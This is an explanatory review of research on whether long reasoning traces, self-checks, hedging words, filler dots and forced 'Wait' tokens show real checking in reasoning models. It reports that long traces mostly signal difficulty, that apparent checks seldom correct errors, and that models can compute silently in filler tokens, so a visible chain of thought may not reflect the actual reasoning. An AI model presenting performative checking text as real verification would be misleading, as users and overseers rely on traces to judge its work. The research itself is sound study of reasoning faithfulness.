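For most models, attempts with a higher review ratio were less often right, though the pattern was weaker on the science questions. The team also scored each review passage on whether it had a stated purpose, giving a full score for a specific trigger, such as a mismatch between two results, and half for a generic reason like "to be safe". Higher scores went with higher accuracy in some models and lower accuracy in others.

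The checks may still have helped. Suppose the 1,000 answers in the earlier example of a working check are all attempts at one question, and the model redoes the 275 flagged ones and gets half of them right. The redone attempts are longer because something had already gone wrong in them. They also contain more review and are right less often than the rest, but the check has still raised overall accuracy.

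So we would expect a negative correlation between length and correctness if the model's checks work, but also if they test nothing and the model writes more when it can't solve the problem. The correlation does count against trusting a long attempt more than a short one, though users tend to trust longer explanations more.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, since its attempts at the maths problems were more often right when they contained more review. Perhaps its checks caught errors that it could usually fix. But a model that added a final check only when its solution had gone smoothly would show the same correlation, even if the check never caught an error.

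### Abandoned branches

Feng and colleagues suspected that length and review were stand-ins for how much of a trace goes into attempts that the model later gives up. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, redraw every trace as a diagram with one node per reasoning step and mark the failed attempts. The failed-step fraction is the number of failed nodes divided by the total number of nodes. A trace of 20 steps, five of them in failed attempts, has a fraction of 0.25.

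"Failed" here means that the model abandoned the step, whether or not the step was incorrect. A trace with an undetected early mistake can therefore have a failed-step fraction of zero and end in a wrong answer. A check that catches an error tends to create an abandoned branch, so the fraction partly counts successful checks.

Even so, a lower failed-step fraction went with higher accuracy in all ten models and on both sets of questions, which was not true of length or review ratio. Another measure from the same diagrams helps to explain why length is an imprecise signal. On the maths problems, nearly all the models did better in attempts with more steps on the shortest path from the problem to the answer. A character count combines these steps with abandoned ones, and more abandoned steps went with failure.

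The team then used each measure to choose between finished attempts. For each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, they generated 64 attempts per model and picked one. Picking the attempt with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random choice, according to the detailed results, while the paper's introduction puts the gain at up to 10%. Picking the shortest attempt, or the one with the least review, also helped most models but by less, and the shortest attempt was no better than a random one for gpt-oss-120b. (For Claude they picked the attempt with the *most* review.)

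Feng and colleagues call this causal evidence, which seems too strong, because choosing among finished attempts doesn't change any of them. The experiment does show that the measures can predict success well enough to be useful, but not always. When the team repeated the selection on other competition problems, choosing the shortest attempt reduced the Qwen models' accuracy to zero. The team suspects that the models had been trained on those problems. It is also possible that the shortest of 64 attempts often broke off or skipped the work.

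Their other experiment did change the traces. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, cut each one off just after an abandoned branch, and let the model continue eight times from there. Then they deleted the branch, or replaced it with a short summary, and let the model continue again. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer:

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
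| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting a branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. The researchers conclude that an abandoned attempt, which stays in the model's input, keeps influencing the model after it backtracks. If so, a model can find an error by checking and still fail to recover from it.

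Some of the gain may have another cause. All of these traces had ended in a wrong answer, so deleting almost any stretch of the text before the cut might have helped a little. Deleting equally long stretches of successful steps would show how much that helps. Replacing the branch with a summary usually preserved most of the gain, which is some evidence that the detail of the branch does harm. But for the first branch in gpt-oss-120b, a summary was barely better than the full text.

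### People who take longer

People may believe that a long attempt is a careful one because, in their experience, this is sometimes true of other people. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared humans and six reasoning models on the same problems. The main test was H-ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

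Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer model traces. On any given puzzle, however, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' traces were longer when they failed. Some people gave up early, which partly explains the difference. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models seem less likely to stop when they are making no progress.

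The results on a set of intuitive reasoning problems pointed the same way, but less firmly. On a set of relational reasoning problems, the sign of the models' correlation depended on whether Wang analysed them separately or together with the humans, and each model made only five to eight errors, so little can be concluded from it. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so Wang was comparing attempts by different models. This makes the study weaker evidence about repeated attempts than the work of Feng and colleagues.

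### Length as a warning sign

If wrong answers tend to come with longer traces, a user could treat length as a warning. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, using six reasoning models and ten sets of questions, most of them about knowledge rather than maths. They measured it by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random wrong answer has a longer trace than a random right one.

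For one of the models, OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC averaged 0.728 and ranged from 0.616 to 0.810 across question sets. Across the models, length predicted correctness about as well as the model's stated confidence did. For the larger models, adding the two signals together predicted correctness better than either alone in 110 of 120 comparisons. Length was a much poorer signal in the models that the reasoning models were built from, and the researchers concluded that reasoning training fundamentally changes the relationship between length and correctness.

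Devic and colleagues considered two simpler explanations: question difficulty, and the bias in GRPO that penalizes long wrong answers too lightly. To test the first, they took 10,000 maths questions that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty, and found that length still predicted correctness better than chance among questions of the same level. The levels were rough, though, and questions within one could still differ a lot. To test the second, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and with the corrected version, Dr. GRPO. The average AUROC rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with Dr. GRPO. These gains are small, but they show that the signal can appear without the bias.

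All six models were based on Qwen2.5, and the signal was weaker on questions that the models mostly got wrong. A year later, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) challenged the conclusion about training. Two of the Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so Althoubi could compare the same model in both modes. The study also included two reasoning models from the Olmo-3 family and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training.

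On MATH-500, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929. The average was 0.872 for models with reasoning training and 0.878 for models without it, including Gemma-3-27B, which had the highest value. Althoubi had predicted in writing, before the analysis, that length would matter more in the reasoning models, and reports that the prediction failed.

Althoubi attributes this to the format of the answer. Open-ended maths problems allow both very short and very long solutions, and on those the AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965. On multiple-choice questions it ranged from 0.521 to 0.798, much like the results of Devic and colleagues. So length can be informative about whether an answer is right even when the model has had no reasoning training. The before-and-after comparison by Devic and colleagues suggests that this training may still strengthen the signal on knowledge questions, where solutions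 vary less in length.

Length was also a weaker signal outside MATH-500. Its AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 in the eight model settings, and Althoubi calls it the least portable signal in the study. Unfamiliar material is probably only part of the reason, since two of the four other question sets were multiple-choice, and one of the open-ended sets produced the 0.965. Whatever the reason, a user can't expect one token count to mark suspicious answers for every kind of question.

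### Hedging words

Words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" seem to be a more direct sign of doubt than length. Devic and colleagues looked for words that tend to appear where the model's next token is hardest to predict. In OpenThinker2-32B, counting the 50 most unpredictable of these words gave an average AUROC of 0.738, slightly better than length. Counting a single word, usually "maybe", gave 0.724, but the researchers picked the best word for each set of questions after seeing the results.

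However, longer traces tend to contain more of any kind of word. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Althoubi found that a count of hedging expressions had an AUROC of 0.807. Althoubi then estimated the expected count from each trace's length and used only the difference between the actual and expected counts. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. This suggests that the hedging count had worked only because it reflected length.

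That result doesn't hold everywhere. On the grid puzzles, Wang found 0.43 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters in wrong traces than in right ones, after adjusting for the puzzle, the model and the length of the trace. On the relational problems, the more notable difference was that wrong traces repeated more five-word sequences than right ones of comparable length. On some tasks, then, hedging may help predict whether an answer is right, even after accounting for length.

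*SELFDOUBT* (2026) proposes a ratio that weighs the hedges in a trace against its explicit self-checks. This seems closer to what a reader wants to know, but the ratio still identifies checks by their wording, so a reassuring sentence could improve the score as much as a real recalculation.

### What length means in different models

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, found that the same length can mean different things in different models. Four models made three attempts at each of 150 MATH-500 problems, and the researchers sorted each model's 450 responses into ten equal groups by length. The table shows accuracy in some of these groups, along with the average length of the longest one:

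| Model | Shortest tenth | Best tenth | Ninth tenth | Longest tenth | Words in longest tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 62.2% | 44.4% | 4,525 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 7,074 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 68.9% | 84.4% | 8,898 |

DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on R1's traces, were most accurate in short to moderate-length responses and very inaccurate in their longest ones. Accuracy fell less with length for Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3, and their longest responses were more accurate than their next-longest group. Zhai and colleagues infer that unusually long responses from the two DeepSeek models are a sign of difficulty with the problem, whereas QwQ and Qwen3 have a lengthy style regardless of difficulty.

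The difference is probably real but smaller than it looks. Each group has only 45 responses and mixes easy and hard problems, a flaw that Feng and colleagues' method was designed to remove. Zhai and colleagues also report a cap of 8,192 tokens, but Qwen3's longest responses averaged 8,898 words, which would not fit. If the cap applied only to the DeepSeek models, many of their longest responses may have been cut off and counted as wrong for that reason. Cutoffs can't explain the whole difference, because R1's accuracy had already dropped to 62% in the ninth group, where responses averaged only 2,580 words.

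The within-question results also suggest that Qwen models are not so different. Feng and colleagues studied three other Qwen 3 models, and their general finding that shorter attempts do better included this family. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a long trace may still be a sign that the answer is wrong, but a weaker one than in R1.

Outside maths and science questions, longer traces sometimes go with slightly better work. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) scored models on a scale that rewards finding the true causal relations in a text and penalizes false ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 in the quarter of cases with its shortest traces and 0.58 in the quarter with its longest. The correlation between trace length and score was below 0.2 in every model, and statistically significant only for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. A long text can contain many causal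 relations, so extra reasoning may help a model find more of them, which is different from checking the ones it has found.

### Difficulty or care

Newer open models still write more when they are wrong. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on four sets of questions, leaving out responses that hit the length limit. With the models pooled, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the question set.

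The two groups overlapped heavily, though. The AUROC of length averaged 0.686, so in almost a third of comparisons between a wrong answer and a right one, the right answer had the longer trace. When Braun and colleagues compared only traces of similar length, this figure naturally fell close to chance, at 0.524. But the AUROC of the tokens' average unpredictability fell only from 0.673 to 0.658. So right and wrong traces of similar length still differ in how predictable their tokens are.

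For most of the models in these studies, an unusually long trace is better evidence that the question was hard for the model than that the model was careful. The evidence for this is strongest for DeepSeek-R1 and the models trained on its traces, and weaker for QwQ and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model for which more review went with better maths results. That is some evidence of care, but it concerns the share of the trace spent on review, not the trace's length. "Unusually long" has to mean long for that model, at that effort setting, on that kind of question. A hard question also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's longest responses were right 84% of the time, more often than six of the nine shorter groups.

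None of these studies covers the current commercial models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The reasoning traces of these models are hidden, so outsiders can't measure review ratio or failed-step fraction, but they can measure length. Anyone willing to pay for 16 attempts at each of a few hundred questions, with the effort setting fixed, could find out whether longer attempts fail more often in these models too.

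## Adding tokens on purpose: filler dots, maze traces and the word "Wait"

A model tends to write more when it has difficulty with a problem, so comparing finished attempts can't show what the extra tokens contributed. To find out, some researchers add tokens themselves. Others train models on traces whose correct length they know, or compare long and short traces that solve a problem the same way.

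### Dots in place of reasoning

The extreme case is extra text with no content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind all the models discussed here, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model must decide whether any three numbers in a list of short numbers add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. For the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, which counts as 0, and so do the second digits.

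One way to solve the puzzle is to write out the sum of every pair (here 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90) and look for a third number that cancels one of them. Half of the training examples had these sums between the question and the answer, and the other half had only a row of dots there. With 12 numbers of three digits each, the model reached 100% accuracy on test questions that had only the dots. Models that had to answer immediately got 66%, close to guessing, even though they trained for five times as long. With six numbers, models could learn the task with or without the dots.

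The dots help because they give the model many more positions at which to calculate. A transformer passes every token through a fixed number of layers, four in this case, and at each layer the calculation at one position can use results from earlier positions. The position of one dot can hold the sum of the first and second numbers, while the next holds the sum of the first and third. The following layer can search for a number that cancels each sum, and the result at the final position shows whether any search succeeded.

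To test whether the dots held such results, Pfau and colleagues froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer, which gathers information from other positions, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the original dots.

Dots can't replace every kind of written step, though. When a model writes down an intermediate result, that result goes back into the first layer, and the next calculation can build on it. A dot carries no intermediate result, so the number of layers still limits how many calculations can build on one another. Dots suit problems that split into many small, independent calculations, such as 3SUM.

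The tokens in an apparent check also give the model room to calculate. Suppose a model writes "let me go over this carefully" and then gets the answer right. The sentence may have helped in the same way a few dots would, by letting the model do a calculation unrelated to going over its work. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful.

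### Filler in recent models

In 2024, large language models seemed unable to benefit from filler dots. Earlier tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no benefit, and the small 3SUM model had needed help to learn to use them. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it got about 71% on a longer version of the task, no better than without dots. In eight of nine runs, showing it written solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones also failed to teach it to use dots.

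Many recent models can use filler without any such training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models 1,000 problems in each of two kinds of arithmetic, with reasoning switched off. The models answered either at once or after a counting sequence from 1 to 100. These are some of the results:

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic, no filler | With filler | 4-digit multiplication, no filler | With filler |
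| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

Opus 4.5 gained 10 points or more on both tasks, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve. (Its programming interface also doesn't let researchers insert the filler into the model's own turn, which may have affected the result.)

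Some of the gain from filler may not come from working on the question. In one multiplication test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from using anything that came before them, including the problem. The filler still helped, perhaps because it changed how the model spread its attention.

There is better evidence that DeepSeek V3 works on the question during filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked it for sums such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Filler raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%, but only when the filler came after the question. The researchers then took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the model's stored results at 100 dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's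 possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots must therefore have carried information about the particular question.

Brauer and colleagues also had Kimi K2.5 write the filler itself. On small systems of equations, its accuracy was 28.7% with no filler, 39.2% after it wrote 25 dots and 45.8% after it wrote 25 numbers. Baherwani and colleagues found no gain for the same model on multi-step arithmetic, so the benefit seems to depend on the task.

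A model can test a property of its answer without writing anything about it, at least in a simple case. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. It did so for 33.5% of odd products when it answered at once and for 44.5% after filler. But a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, so the model only needed the last digit of each. With harder conditions, filler made no significant difference. So a short trace doesn't rule out a silent check, but these results give little reason to expect a demanding silent check.

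### Maze traces with a known correct length

Nobody knows how long a trace should be for an ordinary question. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Performative Thinking?* by training a model from scratch to imitate A\*, an algorithm that finds the shortest route through a maze. A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance left to the goal. It adds that cell's open neighbours to the list and stops when it reaches the goal.

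The algorithm's trace has one entry for each cell it adds to the list and one for each cell it explores, so the length of the correct trace exactly measures how much work a maze requires.

The model had about 380 million parameters and learned from 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, each with its A\* trace and solution. All the mazes came from one generator, Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two open cells. On 1,000 new mazes from the same generator, the model produced a correct route 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when the correct A\* traces were longer. On mazes in the style of the earlier Searchformer project, trace length still varied, but not with the amount of work A\* needed.

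The model did especially badly on grids with no walls. It found a valid route in only 5 of 100 and sometimes kept writing until it hit the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training examples, not on how hard it is.

The open grids are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a grid that is trivial for a person may still require a long A\* search. With the distance estimate that the researchers used, every cell in the rectangle between start and goal has the same estimated total path length, so A\* may explore many of them, depending on how it breaks ties. The Searchformer-style mazes don't have this problem, because the comparison there is with the actual length of the A\* trace. Those results show that a model can write what looks like a long search when the maze doesn't need one.

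It is less clear how far this applies to large reasoning models. The maze model only imitated one algorithm, whereas large models train on many kinds of problems and are rewarded for correct answers. Their traces do tend to get longer as familiar kinds of puzzles get harder.

Two other findings from the lab of Subbarao Kambhampati, who also worked on the maze study, raise doubts about the content of such traces as well as their length. According to Quanta Magazine, his group found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones didn't reduce its performance on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces also sometimes reached the correct solution after writing an invalid trace. In these small models, at least, a correct answer is poor evidence that the steps before it were sound.

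### Long and short traces that follow the same plan

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, returned to traces that models write on their own, but removed one important difference between them. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same question and looked for pairs of traces that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers masked. Wang and Reid then subtracted the accuracy of the shorter traces from that of the longer ones. On MATH-500, the differences were:

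| Models | Longer minus shorter | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 points | +1.0 to +2.7 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 points | −1.0 to 0.0 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 points | −1.6 to +2.3 |

Most reasoning models gained nothing from the extra tokens, though the R1-Distill models gained a little. Models without reasoning training gained more on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where the difference for Mistral-7B was 7.9 points. When Claude Opus 4.8 was used as a second judge of whether the plans matched, results were similar for both groups of reasoning models. For the models without reasoning training, the small gain on MATH-500 became a loss of 2.4 points.

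Across all samples from Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, longer traces were less likely to be correct, with a correlation of −0.25 between length and correctness. The correlation shrank to roughly zero once Wang and Reid's pairing held the plan fixed. So the longer traces had done worse mostly because of the plan the model was following or the trouble it had run into, not because it wrote more.

The researchers then had a language model label the text that appeared only in the longer traces, without telling it which answers were right. Verification was more common when the longer trace was right and the shorter one wrong than in the opposite case, both in the R1-Distill models and in the other reasoning models. Elaboration and restatement were no more common in one case than in the other. Counts of particular words, made without a language model, were consistent with these results.

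This is some of the best evidence so far that text that reads as checking can be useful, but it doesn't quite establish that the checks caught errors. The labels describe what the text looks like, and the models may have checked more when a solution was going well, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have done. The design also probably leaves out some of the most valuable checks, because if a check shows that the whole approach is wrong and the model switches to another, the new trace may no longer match the plan of the shorter one.

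### How more checking can go with more errors

Feng and colleagues found that attempts with a higher review ratio were less often right for most models, which seems to contradict this. But they compared all attempts at a question, whatever plan each one followed. Suppose a model makes 200 attempts at one problem, half with a good plan and half with a poor one. It checks its work more often when the plan is poor, because more goes wrong. With invented numbers, the results could be:

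| Plan | Right, with a check | Right, without a check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Poor | 36 of 80 (45%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All attempts | 55 of 100 (55%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Under either plan, attempts that include a check are 5 points more accurate than those that don't. Across all attempts, however, those with a check are right far less often, because most of them follow the poor plan. A similar pattern could explain both findings.

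The two studies also measured different things. Feng and colleagues' review ratio is the share of the whole trace spent on review, including rereading and restating, which made no difference in Wang and Reid's pairs. If rereading and restating made up most of that review, a smaller amount of useful checking could easily go unnoticed.

In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid gave six models a worked solution to a GSM8K problem, about 19 words long and missing the last step, and asked for the answer. Padding the solution to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher with a fuller version of the same solution, about 139 words long, than with the padded one.

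Filler did little in Wang and Reid's experiment, although it had helped DeepSeek V3 and Opus 4.5 a lot. One likely reason is that those two models had no written steps. In Wang and Reid's experiment, most of the solution was already written out, so the model had less left to calculate silently.

### Forcing a model to continue

Researchers can also make a model keep reasoning when it would otherwise stop. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Whenever the model was about to end its trace, their software suppressed the end marker and added "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to answer. After the added "Wait", it recounts and finds three.

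With this method, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, then levelled off. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to two more correct answers. Suppressing the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word mattered little. When the software suppressed the end marker twice, the model solved 16 problems with "Wait" and 15 with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word. On graduate-level science questions, the model scored 59.6% with any of the three words, 57.6% without intervention, and 55.1% when the software suppressed the end marker but added no word.

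The work became known for a graph in which accuracy rises steadily with the number of reasoning tokens. Wu (2025) found in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that most of the rise came from the other half of the method, which cuts traces short. A model forced to answer early gets more questions wrong, so the graph slopes upwards even if making the model continue past its natural stopping point doesn't improve accuracy.

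Wu also added "Wait" to the finished responses of four other models. On AIME 2024, averaged over repeated runs, the first "Wait" had these effects:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

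These models got many problems wrong, so a check had errors to find. If most of the answers had been right, leaving them unchanged wouldn't prove that the check was empty. Going by its percentages, R1-Distill got 20 of 90 answers wrong, yet it changed only one answer. If we count a changed answer as a flagged error, the extra "Wait" led the model to detect at most 5% of its errors, though it may already have caught the ones it could catch in its original trace. Qwen2.5-72B changed 27 of its 90 answers but had only one more right afterwards, so its problem was not a reluctance to change.

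Wu found that the models often repeated their first solution, sometimes after a phrase such as "let's carefully re-check this". They could also switch back and forth between answers. One model, asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, chose 9.11, switched to the correct answer, 9.8, after the first "Wait", and went back to 9.11 after the second.

### The rise and fall with repeated "Wait"

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used the method to produce much longer traces from three R1-Distill models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy rose and then fell in all three models and on all three sets of maths problems. The shortest traces were produced by capping their length, so part of the rise may again come from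 no longer cutting the model off.

The fall from 87.3% to 70.3% is harder to explain away. Out of 1,000 questions, the model lost at least 170 right answers when it was forced to reason longer, about a fifth of those it had. If the forced reasoning also corrected some wrong answers, the model lost even more right ones.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that extra thinking mainly makes a model's answers more varied. In their simplified picture, answers are points on a line, spread in a bell curve around the model's typical answer. The reward follows another bell curve, centred on the right answer. If $d$ is the distance between the two centres and $V$ is the sum of the two curves' variances (a measure of how wide they are), the average reward is

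$$\bar{r}=\frac{e^{-d^2/2V}}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}$$

If the model's typical answer is far from the right one, more variety helps at first because more answers land near the right one by luck. This works until $V$, which grows with the variety, reaches $d^2$. After that, the answers are too scattered. If the typical answer is already right, more variety only lowers accuracy. On this account, accuracy can rise for a while even if the model can't recognise any errors.

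The researchers found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became more varied with each added "Wait". This fits their explanation, but a model that caught some real errors would also vary its answers more. The line is also a crude picture of maths problems, where a nearly correct answer is still marked wrong. The researchers got better results by spending the same number of tokens on several independent attempts and taking the most common answer, which was up to 22% more accurate than one long trace.

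All these results on "Wait" are from 2025 and mostly concern small open models. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the leading commercial models, because they can choose an effort setting but can't stop the model from ending its hidden reasoning trace.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. In one task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must work out how many fruits you have, which is always two.

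The researchers compared trace lengths in two ways. They asked for more or less reasoning with phrases such as "think harder" and a token budget. They also had each model answer every question five times without mentioning length, and ranked the five responses from shortest to longest.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with long traces under both methods. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. But it didn't get worse when the researchers asked it to reason more, so confusion may have caused the long responses rather than resulted from them. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, though it also wrote shorter traces on this task.

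The traces give some idea of what went wrong. Models focused on the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then returned to the details and ended up wrong. Anyone skimming such a trace would probably think the model was being thorough, since it was trying to use everything in the prompt.

On logic puzzles in which each clue rules out some possibilities, the two methods' results differed more. Most models did worse in their longer natural responses, but asking for more reasoning improved some models and had no clear effect on others. Ranking natural responses has the same weakness as other comparisons between finished attempts. On ordinary arithmetic sets, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. Ghosal and colleagues found a decline on GSM8K, but they had forced much smaller models to continue long past the point where the models would have stopped.

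*Lost in the Noise* (2026) applies the ranking method to four other sets of tasks. Without misleading material in the prompt, longer responses were less accurate on two sets and more accurate on the other two. With misleading material, they were less accurate on all four sets for every model tested. The misleading material also made the models write more overall, so a long trace may be a sign that something in the prompt has misled the model.

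## What models do after they first reach an answer

A reasoning model often states an answer partway through its trace and then keeps writing. If it checks the answer anywhere, it seems most likely to do so in this later text. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the answer changes there, without forcing the models to write more than they normally would.

They used eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote 3,427 traces on five sets of maths problems. It made 32 attempts at each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, four at each of 83 problems from the easier AMC competition, and one at each of 675 olympiad problems and the 500 MATH-500 problems.

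### Candidate answers

A second model, gpt-oss-120b, read the problem and the trace line by line and marked every line that contained a candidate answer. A line counted if it stated what the problem asked for or left only a trivial step to get there. For example, if the problem asks for the last three digits of $N$ and a line gives $N=7000456$, the candidate answer is 456. A separate program checked whether the candidate answers were right by comparing them with the known solution.

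Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidates a reflection, and sort reflections into five types:

| Answer before | Answer after | Kind of reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

An advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend on words like "wait". In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) blocked a long list of such words in two small R1-Distill models. The models could still verify and revise their work in plainer language, and a word count would have missed those checks.

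Four people reviewed 426 of the marked candidates and judged about 94% of them correct. They looked only at lines that gpt-oss-120b had marked, so the number of candidates it missed is unknown.

Over 90% of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and usually under 2% corrected one. Reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers.

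Kang and colleagues also report that models reflect more on easier problems, but this depends on how one measures reflection. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 candidates on MATH-500 and only 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025. However, all eight models wrote fewer tokens after the first answer on MATH-500 than on either AIME set. Qwen3-8B averaged 2,345 tokens on MATH-500 and 3,705 on AIME 2025. Reflection still made up more of its trace on MATH-500 (48%, compared with 23% on AIME 2025) because it reached its first answer much sooner there. The model seems to have made more but shorter checks on the easier problems.

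### What a perfect checker would do

A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, so a high share of confirmatory reflections is hard to interpret on its own. Kang and colleagues' tables allow a rough comparison with a perfect checker. Across all its traces, Qwen3-8B stated about five candidate answers per trace, a first answer followed by four reflections, and about 21% of its first answers were wrong. A perfect checker with the same first answers and number of reflections would correct every wrong answer at the first reflection and confirm the right answer from then on. In 100 traces, about 21 of its 400 reflections would be corrective, and the other 95% would be confirmatory.

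We therefore can't tell from the confirmatory share whether the models were checking. The corrective share is a bit more informative, since 2% is well below 5%, but it also depends on how often a model repeats itself. If Qwen3-8B restated every answer twice as often, its corrective share would roughly halve, even though it fixed the same number of errors.

### How many wrong first answers get repaired

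A better measure is the repair rate, the share of wrong first answers that end up right. Let $p$ be the accuracy of first answers and $q$ the accuracy of final answers. If the model repairs a share $r$ of its wrong first answers and loses a share $l$ of its right ones, then

$$q=p(1-l)+(1-p)r \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{q-p}{1-p}=r-\frac{p}{1-p}\,l$$

Kang and colleagues report $p$ and $q$ but not $r$ and $l$, so their tables give only the left-hand side of the second equation. This is a net repair rate, which counts each lost right answer against a repaired wrong one. It can't be higher than the true repair rate, and it can be negative. These are the net rates for four of the problem sets, along with a figure based on each model's average accuracy over all five:

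| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Olympiad | MATH-500 | All five sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 0% | 8% | 23% | 45% | 11% |
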